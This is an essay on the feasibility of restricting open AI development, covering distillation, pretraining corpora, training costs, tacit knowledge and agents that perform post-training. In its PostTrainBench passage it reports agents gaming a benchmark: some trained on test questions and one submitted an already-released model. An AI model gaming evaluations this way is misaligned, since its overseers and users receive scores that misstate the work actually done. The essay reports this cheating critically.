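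The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, months after R1. The mistake doesn't disprove the general accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details. If the agencies are broadly right, some datasets made with newer open-weight teachers will contain abilities that came indirectly from closed models, and the datasets' builders won't be able to tell how much.

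In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning.

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, explains why hidden reasoning is worth protecting. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Those trained on a teacher's exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. This fits the evidence from open datasets that the detailed steps matter. It also means a company can keep competitors from copying some of a model's value while still showing users a summary.

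OpenAI says it has become much better at preventing the extraction of protected reasoning. In its own tests, attempts to extract such reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that hiding the full reasoning makes agents harder to supervise, because users need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. This would also be a problem under a tool-only regime, which is meant partly to preserve supervision.

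Anthropic has added systems that detect suspicious usage patterns, and it checks some kinds of account more strictly. It also shares information about these campaigns with other laboratories, and Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes similar cooperation between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the US government to act, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could also solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

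### Why nobody can recall a dataset

Deleting a published dataset from its hosting site doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and the same is true of a released model. The common open licences also don't let a publisher withdraw permission from those people.

The files are also small. The longer trajectories in Raoof and colleagues' matched comparison averaged about 15,000 tokens, so 100,000 of them would take up roughly 6 gigabytes as plain text and fit on a cheap memory stick. A thousand reasoning traces would fit in an email attachment.

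Even if every copy of the dataset disappeared, much of its effect would remain. Models trained on it would still exist, and anyone could use them as teachers for new models. Other developers may have added its examples to their own datasets. Raoof and colleagues also published the code that generates their data, and the weights of their teacher model are public, so another team could make a similar dataset if it could pay for the computation.

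Datasets lose more value by aging than by being deleted. The TMax experiments showed that training on existing trajectories can make a newer model worse, presumably because the model already performs better than the examples. The trajectories are still useful for older or weaker base models.

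## Open pretraining corpora and models trained from scratch

Klear, OpenThoughts-Agent and the agents trained on OpenSWE all began as Qwen models, which Alibaba pretrained. If developers stopped releasing weights, those models would slowly fall behind, and somebody outside the large companies would have to pretrain a better one. Pretraining takes several trillion tokens of text, training code and many chips. Anyone can now download the text and the code.

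Much of this material comes from the developers of fully open models, who publish their data, code and recipe as well as the weights.

### From web crawl to training mix

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free web archive run by a nonprofit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI turned it into Dolma 3, the corpus for its Olmo 3 models.

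1. The team took 104 crawls, ending in December 2024, and extracted the readable text from the code of each page. This gave 252.6 billion documents.
2. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites and pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols. A small classifier identified the language of each page, and the team kept only English. About 38.8 billion documents remained.
3. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near copies, such as one article on several sites, left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages, such as page headers, from inside the documents.
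4. Two more classifiers gave each document one of 24 topics and one of 20 quality levels.
5. To choose the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture. The chosen mixture has far more science and software pages than the web does. The best pages appear up to seven times, and the worst don't appear at all.

The team added academic PDFs from its own crawler, code from GitHub, mathematics pages and Wikipedia. Web pages make up 76% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, PDFs 14% and code 7%.

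Pretraining on this mix is followed by midtraining on 100 billion tokens of better material. More than half of that text is synthetic, and about 8% consists of reasoning traces. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of the traces, and Gemini and Qwen models wrote others. In a small trial, adding reasoning exercises written by the two OpenAI models raised scores by about 14 points on a mathematics test, and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests.

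"From scratch" therefore means that the weights start as random numbers, though other models may still have contributed. *K2-V2* (2025), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes a corpus with about 950 billion words of questions and answers generated by Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. A ban on releasing weights would not remove text that other models have already written. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is also evidence that a large company can do without such text.

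### Four public corpora

| Corpus | Size | Sources | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | Attribution licence on the collection |
| Dolma 3 | 9.3 trillion tokens, from which the team drew Olmo 3's mix | Common Crawl, PDFs, code, mathematics, Wikipedia | Attribution licence on the collection |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, with some pages rewritten by models | Common Crawl's terms of use |
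| Common Pile | 8 terabytes, or roughly 1.8 trillion tokens | Public-domain and openly licensed text | An open licence or no copyright for every document |

(The token count for the Common Pile assumes 4.5 bytes per token, as in Dolma 3's web text.)

The first three corpora draw on many of the same pages and differ mainly in filtering, so adding their sizes together would overstate the amount of distinct text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) also introduces FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text. FineWeb comes with its processing code, and Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (2024) comes with the classifiers and recipes used to produce it. If both corpora disappeared, a group could therefore rebuild something close to them from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's raw archive would be harder to replace, because nobody can now crawl the web as it was in 2015.

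An attribution licence on a collection of web pages gives no rights in the pages themselves, most of which belong to people who never agreed to their use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by including only public-domain and openly licensed text. This restriction makes it smaller, with about a third as many tokens as Olmo 3's pretraining used. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, and these performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were good small models in 2023 but poor agents.

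The Swiss project Apertus excluded restrictively licensed sources, removed personal information and respected website owners' requests not to be crawled, even for pages collected before the request. It still had enough text to train on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Stricter enforcement of such rules would thus make corpora smaller or worse, but it wouldn't make pretraining impossible.

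A corpus is also hard to withdraw, though it is much larger than a set of trajectories. Dolma 3's web text is 36.5 terabytes uncompressed, which would fit on two large hard drives.

### The fully open models

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Published besides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Hugging Face | 3 billion | 11 trillion | Data mixture, settings and code |
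| Apertus 1.0 (2025) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Data pipelines, training code and intermediate checkpoints |
| Marin (2025) | A project led from Stanford University | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | Data, code and records of experiments |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | Data for every stage, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints |
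| K2-V2 (2025) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | 70 billion | 12 trillion | Complete training data and training history |

(A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Apertus, Marin and Olmo 3 also come in smaller sizes.)

Ettinger and colleagues tested several of these models alongside open-weight models. The scores below are for the versions trained to follow instructions or to reason.

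| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion | 78.1 | 83.3 | 57.5 |
| K2-V2, 70 billion | 70.3 | 78.4 | 64.0 |
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion | 0.1 | 9.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion (open-weight) | 70.9 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5, 32 billion (open-weight) | 56.3 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion (open-weight) | 22.9 | 39.0 | 45.0 |

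(LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.)

Olmo 3.1 did better than Qwen3 at mathematics but worse at programming and science. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on about six times as many tokens. Olmo 3.1 also beat DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, except on science. So a good reasoning model of this size no longer has to be built on a Qwen base model.

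Apertus used about six times as much pretraining compute as Olmo 3 but did worse in mathematics. Its near-zero score on AIME mostly reflects its lack of reasoning training, but its base model was also weaker, scoring 39.7% on a set of mathematics tests compared with 61.9% for Olmo 3's. The developers had devoted much of their training budget to languages that these tests don't cover, and they had fewer data sources to choose from. Marin's base model, which is the same size as Olmo 3's and was trained on slightly more text, scored 49.3%. A group with enough compute still needs suitable data, which Dolma 3 now provides.

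SmolLM3 is much smaller than the others and can run on a laptop. Hugging Face found it better than the 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, that AMD trained entirely on its own chips. AMD published checkpoints, data mixtures and code for every stage, so an open recipe no longer requires Nvidia hardware. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on another 2 trillion tokens, including images and audio, and added an optional reasoning mode. They also published the fine-tuning examples. They acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones.

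### Agents built on Nvidia's open data

The universities and nonprofits have concentrated on reasoning and simple tool use. The best evidence about agents comes from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, which is almost fully open. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company releases only data it has the right to redistribute, which it describes as most of the training data. An outsider would have to find substitutes for the rest.

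The largest model in the family has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares its base model with those of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Mistral Large 3. Nvidia's model scored 82.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.4% for the best of the others, and 50.0% on GPQA, compared with 43.4%. It did worse on some common-sense tests.

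These results may overstate the model's ability. Nvidia generated practice questions from the training portions of many public benchmarks and added them to the corpus. In a separate trial on another Nemotron model, adding such questions raised the GPQA score from 30.8% to 41.9%. Nvidia didn't use the test questions themselves, but a model trained on a test's format will probably do better on the test than on ordinary work.

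*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a more direct measure of agent skill for the middle-sized model, which solved 60.5% of SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, at about the same size, solved 66.4%, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solved 41.9%. The updated model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reached 51.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, about a point less than MAI-Thinking-1, and 62.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Nvidia built it from Nemotron 3 Super instead of training from scratch, and used its own larger model as a teacher.

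Part of the improvement came from the corpus. Before post-training, Nvidia trained the updated model on 65 billion tokens of whole code repositories, issues paired with their fixes, commit histories, build logs and agent trajectories. When models with and without this stage received the same fine-tuning, the stage raised scores from 48.4% to 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold, and from 6.4% to 10.4% on a harder benchmark. A pretraining corpus can therefore directly make a model a better agent, as well as giving it general knowledge. Most of these types of material are public on GitHub.

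Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training still relied on other companies' released weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced about 370,000 examples of command-line work, and models from MiniMax, Alibaba and Zhipu AI produced trajectories for software repair and web search. The Nemotron family shows that a company can train its own base model instead of starting from another company's, but it doesn't show whether the company could have built an equally good agent without using other companies' models as teachers.

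### The cost of a run

A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. To process a token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, which makes six. For a mixture of experts, *N* counts only the active parameters.

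Dolma 3's mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, but the team stopped the 32-billion-parameter run at 5.5 trillion. The formula gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Each Nvidia H100 chip processed about 1,960 tokens a second, so the run should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. In practice, the team used 512 chips for about 9.5 days and 1,024 chips for another 35 days, or about 980,000 chip-hours in total. The difference includes time lost to crashes and to other periods when the system ran below full speed.

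At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, this stage cost just under $2 million. They estimate that the whole process, including midtraining, post-training and the evaluation of the first reasoning model, took 56 days and cost $2.75 million. Karpathy's *nanochat* runs in 2026 cost about $3 per chip-hour, which would raise the total to $4.1 million. Neither total includes salaries, earlier experiments on smaller models or the extra three weeks of reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1.

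The same rate gives a rough price for the other models, assuming that they needed as many chip-hours per operation as Olmo 3.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Pretraining cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 2.0 × 10²³ | $0.4 million |
| Olmo 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $2 million |
| Marin | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $2.3 million |
| K2-V2 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| Apertus 1.0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $12 million |
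| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | $12 million |

The last figure is the least certain, because Nvidia used newer chips and a 4-bit number format that speeds up training. All six models fall below Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

These prices will probably fall. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and at that rate a model as good as Olmo 3 would cost about $28,000 in five years. But GPT-2 is far smaller than Olmo 3, and the trend may not hold for larger models.

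### Who can pay

A company with a few million dollars can afford a run like Olmo 3's, and for a government the amount is trivial. AMD and Nvidia have a commercial reason to give recipes away, since they sell the chips needed to follow them. Some projects are meant to give their country or region a model it controls, as in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

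Few universities could raise $12 million for one model, but some have access to public supercomputers. Apertus was trained on Alps, a machine at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant from the centre for the work. A university group in a country with such a machine has to win a competition for computing time instead of raising that money.

All but very rich individuals are far from being able to train a model like Olmo 3 from scratch. The eight-chip machine on which Karpathy matched GPT-2 in three hours would need about 14 years for Olmo 3's pretraining alone.

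A newcomer also has to keep a long training run from failing. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training became unstable twice, and each time its prediction errors began to rise. Nvidia's engineers traced the first instability, after about 8 trillion tokens, to a change that reduced the precision used to add up some weight adjustments. They never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion. They went back to an earlier checkpoint, began the final phase of training early and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens. A less experienced team might have spent its whole budget before finding a workaround.

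### Training over the internet

In a normal pretraining run, chips exchange updates after every step, so they need a very fast network and are usually housed in a single building. Distributed training lets groups in different places pool their chips by exchanging updates less often. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) completed the largest such run up to that time in *Covenant-72B*, training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections.

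Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each participant's machine trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, then calculated how the weights had changed. It uploaded only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, which made the upload more than 146 times smaller. It saved the remaining changes and added most of their value to the next round. Every machine then downloaded the others' changes and applied the average. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time training, compared with about 82% in INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run with a 10-billion-parameter model.

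Anyone could join and be paid through a blockchain, so the organisers had to detect cheating. A program checked whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. A participant whose update helped more on the other text had probably copied someone else's work and received a negative score. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 in each round.

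The finished base model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, after training it on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B therefore roughly matched a data-centre model more than two years old, but it was well behind the best open models of its own time.

The main reason is scale. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the compute used for Olmo 3. With the settings Lidin and colleagues report, the same pool of machines would need about six months for a run of Olmo 3's size. Larger models also seem feasible, since *DiLoCoX* (2025) demonstrates a similar method with 107 billion parameters on a 1-gigabit network.

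Distributed training helps small companies and university departments that own a server or two and could not build a cluster. About 20 of them could together train a base model that none could train alone. Pretraining is still not affordable for individuals, because distributing it leaves total computation about the same and a server with eight B200 chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A distributed training run would be harder for a regulator to find than one in a single data centre. Covenant-72B was easy to see because its organisers recruited openly, coordinated the work on a public blockchain and exchanged updates through one company's cloud storage. A secret group could use private servers instead, but would then have to find participants it trusted.

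## What published recipes leave out

A group with a base model, a set of environments and a published recipe still has to make them work together, and papers leave out some of what this takes. The hardest part to pass on is tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can, so documents and files alone can't convey it.

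### Lasers, bombs and software

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how one such skill spread among physicists. The skill was building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

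Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. The laser builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one made a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

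Collins gives a simpler example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone working from the circuit diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, but the lead to the top electrode is then too long for the laser to work. People who have seen another laboratory's laser build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

MacKenzie and Spinardi found that nuclear weapons design also depended on practical skill. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected trouble producing plutonium or enriched uranium, but not turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its job would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

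An American experiment suggests that published sources can be enough to produce a design. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew little about nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources, and they did, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they didn't have to build the bomb, and the laser laboratories failed at the building stage.

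Anyone can copy software exactly, unlike a laser or a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi count computer files as a way of passing on explicit rather than tacit knowledge. A complete training script contains every setting, including those its programmer never thought about, whereas a circuit diagram doesn't show where the capacitor stands. A newcomer can run the script, compare the results with the published ones and try again the next day.

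This objection is strong for anything developers put in the files, weaker for the skill of getting those files to run on other machines, and irrelevant to material developers keep back. The difference between skill and withheld material matters to a regulator because a company can publish a private dataset overnight, while a skill spreads only as people practise it or somebody automates it.

### Failed experiments and filtering decisions

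Recipes usually describe only the run that worked, so a newcomer may have to repeat the earlier failures. An exception is *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), a guide by Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tasks from professionals. Mercor used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters. In each task, the agent is placed in a simulated company with documents, spreadsheets, chat and email, and given work that a management consultant, investment banker or corporate lawyer might do. Training raised the model's score on Mercor's benchmark of 480 such tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%.

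Before that run, Mercor tried changes to the algorithm on a smaller model. Penalising long attempts didn't help at any setting. Ignoring attempts that ran over the length limit lowered the score by 1.5 points, although a similar change had raised the DAPO team's mathematics score by 6 points. Mercor had to test the model three times after each change, because a single test could be off by 1 to 3 points. A group without the computing power to repeat its tests could easily adopt a change that had no effect.

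The most useful change, worth 3.9 points, was to give each task equal weight when averaging over attempts of different lengths. Mercor says that most open training libraries give every token in a batch equal weight instead, so someone who copied one of them exactly would have missed this change. Mercor's attempts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, so with equal token weights, the tasks with the longest attempts dominated the training. DAPO's published formula also gives each task equal weight.

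The right way to filter data is also hard to guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to do post-training, using trajectories of stronger models doing the same job. One filter removed trajectories with bad habits, such as trying one recipe after another without looking at the mistakes of the model being trained. A second removed trajectories in which that model had not improved. On a short test of post-training skill, the Qwen model scored 30.7 with only the first filter, 26.1 with only the second and 53.3 with both.

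Discarding failed attempts had made little difference for Klear and *OpenThoughts*. A team that relied on those results would have skipped the second filter and lost more than 40% of the score. The exact gap is uncertain because the test has only 12 combinations of model and subject. Gao and colleagues have published their data, so others can benefit from the filters without discovering them.

### Private tasks and graders

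Mercor released its training script, the trained weights and the records of its tests, but not the 1,928 tasks it trained on. It describes the format of the tasks so that others can write their own. If Mercor had also withheld the weights, outsiders would have a good training system but no tasks to train on except the 480 public benchmark tasks, which they would need for testing.

The missing tasks probably account for most of the gain. No single change to the algorithm added more than 3.9 points, while training as a whole added 10 to 12 points to both models. Mercor concludes that data matter more than algorithms, but it sells data and so has an interest in that conclusion. An earlier run with different training software offers some support, since fewer than 1,000 expert tasks nearly doubled an open model's score (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026).

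A grader can be as hard to replace as a task. Mercor's model had much more trouble learning from tasks that a program graded by comparing files before and after the attempt than from other tasks, because the program extracted the files' contents poorly. The model could learn from these tasks once Mercor switched to another comparison tool.

Companies now sell private environments. Surge AI, another data company, has built Corecraft, a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 tools and more than 2,500 entities. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that training in it also improved agents on other kinds of task. If so, a developer that buys such an environment can use it to improve an agent at more than the job it simulates.

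Mercor's sales give a rough idea of what AI companies will pay for environments. According to Contrary Research, its annualised revenue rose from $75 million in February 2025 to $450 million that October. Customers spent less than this on environments, because the total includes other work, such as writing examples for supervised fine-tuning. Building all of OpenSWE's software environments cost about 0.2% of $450 million. Developers are probably paying for people who can set a realistic legal or banking task and judge the result, because they can't collect that expertise automatically from GitHub.

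### Six attempts to repeat open recipes

*Opportunities in the Open-Source Agentic RL Landscape* (Wang, June 2026) describes open training recipes as fragments, with no widely used system that covers the whole process. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a log on Wang's website, records a team's attempts to repeat six projects that train agents with reinforcement learning.

| Project | Outcome | What happened |
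|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Success | Score on held-back tasks rose from about 15.5% to 51% |
| Search-R1 | Success | Steady improvement at answering questions by searching a local collection of documents |
| Echo | Partial | Ordinary GRPO raised the score from 25.4% to 30.8%, but the project's new method crashed |
| τ-bench, retail | Partial | Score rose from 73.9% to 79.1%, but each training step took about 20 minutes |
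| Polar | Abandoned | Rewards kept going up and down, with many software faults |
| slime's coding agent | Never started | The team lacked the required sandbox service, and the example included no training tasks |

The Endless Terminals result is less impressive than it looks, because the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks and the team started from tasks that the original project had already filtered. Even after that filtering, 138 of the 2,492 containers failed to build because of problems such as network restrictions and missing programs.

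The team names missing data as the main reason it couldn't fully repeat Echo and Polar. This is plausible for Echo, whose developers had not published 6,170 of their 8,770 tasks, but less so for Polar, whose tasks came from R2E-Gym, which is public. For Polar, the team used 293 tasks instead of 4,500 and a model an eighth of the size, and its program couldn't detect agents that had stopped responding. Because the run differed in all these ways at once, it is impossible to tell which difference made it fail.

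In the τ-bench run, the chips that generated the agent's replies sat almost idle while they waited for another company's model to play the customer. Search-R1 was easier because everything ran locally, but the team still found a serious bug. The program let the model keep writing after finishing a search request, then trained it on the extra text. The bug didn't crash the program, so a less careful team might have settled for a worse model without knowing why.

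### Infrastructure and judgment

Mercor had similar trouble at a larger scale. It read through the untrained models' attempts and found that the software had caused some of the failures. A tool for editing presentations returned nothing even when it had worked, and a PDF reader scrambled tables. Repairing such faults raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69%, roughly what a full pass through the training tasks would have added without the repairs.

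Some faults are harder to see, such as training a model on different tokens from the ones it generated. For example, a model might write "football" as two tokens, "foot" and "ball", but when the training program converts the text back into tokens, it gets the single token "football". The program then adjusts the probability of a token the model never chose. Mercor rewrote its agent software to keep the original tokens.

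Keeping a training run stable takes judgment about which warning signs matter. Mercor compared the log probabilities from the software that generates attempts with those from the software that updates the weights, and treated an average difference below 0.03 as healthy. Through this check, it found an error that appeared only when it combined three particular features. Mercor also trained on just 32 tasks first, because a model that can't learn a handful of tasks won't learn 2,000.

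Mercor could write those checks down, but it had more trouble explaining how it chose between runs. It preferred agents that took many short steps and rarely misused their tools. It admits that it has no rigorous justification for this preference, except that such runs also scored best. One of the laser builders told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how his device worked. Nvidia's engineers similarly fixed an instability in Nemotron 3 Ultra that they never explained.

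### Libraries and people

Engineers are building more of this knowledge into software. Mercor used a private training system for its runs in January and February 2026. By September it had reproduced the gains with SkyRL, a free library from a Berkeley laboratory and the company Anyscale, and had published its fixes. SkyRL's developers are adding a component that keeps track of the original tokens, so later users won't have to write their own. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model to 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified for less than half the cost of earlier models with similar scores.

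Companies also rent out working systems. Prime Intellect offers two open libraries, one for environments and one for training, and runs training for customers on its own machines. It has more than 10,000 chips, according to AI Engineer (2026). Other engineers publish written accounts of what they have learned, as He, Wang and Li (2026) did for agent training infrastructure.

There was less of this openness in the laser case, where Collins found that British university laboratories rarely helped one another, even after he told them who else was working on the same problem. By contrast, the team that found the Search-R1 bug planned to send its fix to the library's developers, who can then pass it on to every user.

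Knowledge that isn't built into software can still move with people. Four of the 12 transfers that Collins mapped involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. An AI engineer who changes jobs would still remember which experiments failed, whatever the rules on publication. Unlike a software library, which anyone can download, hiring mostly helps organisations that can afford such engineers.

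### Agents that do post-training

AI agents can now supply part of the missing skill. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a small base model, one Nvidia H100 chip, internet access and 10 hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark. It provides no training code or data. It uses four base models and seven benchmarks, covering subjects from mathematics to health advice. Agents may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and an AI judge checks for cheating.

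In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a 4-billion-parameter Google model to write Python functions. Opus's first attempt used about 203,000 examples and timed out with less than half the training done. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, then tracked down a missing file that kept the test program from loading the model. After a last round with 30,000 examples, the model scored 37.3%, up from 0%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus fees, plus chip rental.

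| Agent or reference | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026 results) | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer system (November 2026 results) | 39.0% |
| The developers' own finished models | 51.1% |

The best agent in March closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the finished ones, and the best in November closed 72%. The comparison is approximate because the organisers made it harder to cheat on the benchmark in July.

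Much of the early progress was easy. Base models often fail because they put the answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt raise their average to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% by simple fine-tuning, and thought that approaching 50% would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods. Agents have now gone beyond the easy early gains, but they are still much better at training models in narrow skills than in reasoning. Models trained with TrainExplorer averaged 92.0% at calling software functions, compared with 85.0% for the developers' finished models, but only 11.4% on AIME 2025, where the finished models averaged 29.2%. Each run also trains a model for a single benchmark, whereas the developers wanted models that could do many things.

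Cheating makes the agents less useful to an outsider. The judge flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs, mostly for using test questions in training. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the finished model that Alibaba had already released. A group relying on such an agent could end up with a model that does well only on the test, or one it could have downloaded.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) is also evidence of how agents use published research. One agent selects methods from a library of more than 300 papers on data and training. Other agents then change one part of the training at a time and work out what each change did. On the smallest base model, the system scored 37.8% with the stage that draws on the papers and 32.5% without it. The papers may account for less than the full 5.3-point difference, because that stage also does the planning.

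Gao and colleagues built a dataset of post-training work by converting research papers and existing benchmarks into 281 training tasks, having strong models attempt them, and keeping 324 sessions after filtering. The laser builders had to learn in person how an experienced colleague chose parts and corrected mistakes, but anyone can copy a recording of a strong model doing the equivalent work. Before fine-tuning, the 35-billion-parameter student model completed a training run in only 15 of PostTrainBench's 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same setup. The student remained weak at training models for hard mathematics, because the stronger models had rarely succeeded at it and so provided few good examples.

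### A delay of uncertain length

The missing knowledge delays outsiders but doesn't stop them permanently. DAPO's developers took about two months to fill the gaps in DeepSeek's report, and Mercor took about seven months to move its results from a private training system to a public one. Even the laser, which nobody could copy from a file, reached several British laboratories within 18 months of its announcement.

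Delays are likely to be longest for skills that are expensive to practice. PostTrainBench uses one chip and models of at most 4 billion parameters, so its scores are weak evidence that an agent could keep hundreds of machines working together or rescue a long pretraining run. A large company can afford to learn these skills from its own failures, but a university group may have to wait until somebody publishes a fix. The group may also never be able to afford thousands of tasks written by bankers and lawyers. It could have a model write substitutes, as the TMax team did for command-line work, but a program can check a command-line task far more easily than it can check legal advice.

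The delays measured so far have been short partly because other people kept publishing. Mercor used a public library, TrainExplorer's agents read public papers, and Gao and colleagues gave their models public datasets to train with. Without new public material, outsiders and their agents would have to work out more by trial and error, and current evidence doesn't show how much longer that would take.

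## How much of the result is due to the recipe

If a group rebuilds an agent that solves 60% of SWE-bench Verified, that result depends on the base model, the recipe, the scaffold and often a teacher model that wrote the training examples. Restricting recipes would achieve little if most of the ability came from the base model. The same would be true of restricting weights if a good recipe worked on almost any base model.

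### The trouble with before-and-after scores

Developers usually report a model's score before and after training, but the difference can overstate what the recipe contributed, because the first score can be low for reasons that have little to do with ability. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) explain that base models score near zero on SWE-bench Verified because they can't reliably write a valid command for the scaffold. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) uses an evaluation method meant for base models and reports scores from 7% to 38% for six of them. If a recipe took the best of the six to 60%, it would seem to add about 60 points measured from the near-zero score, but 22 points measured from 38%.

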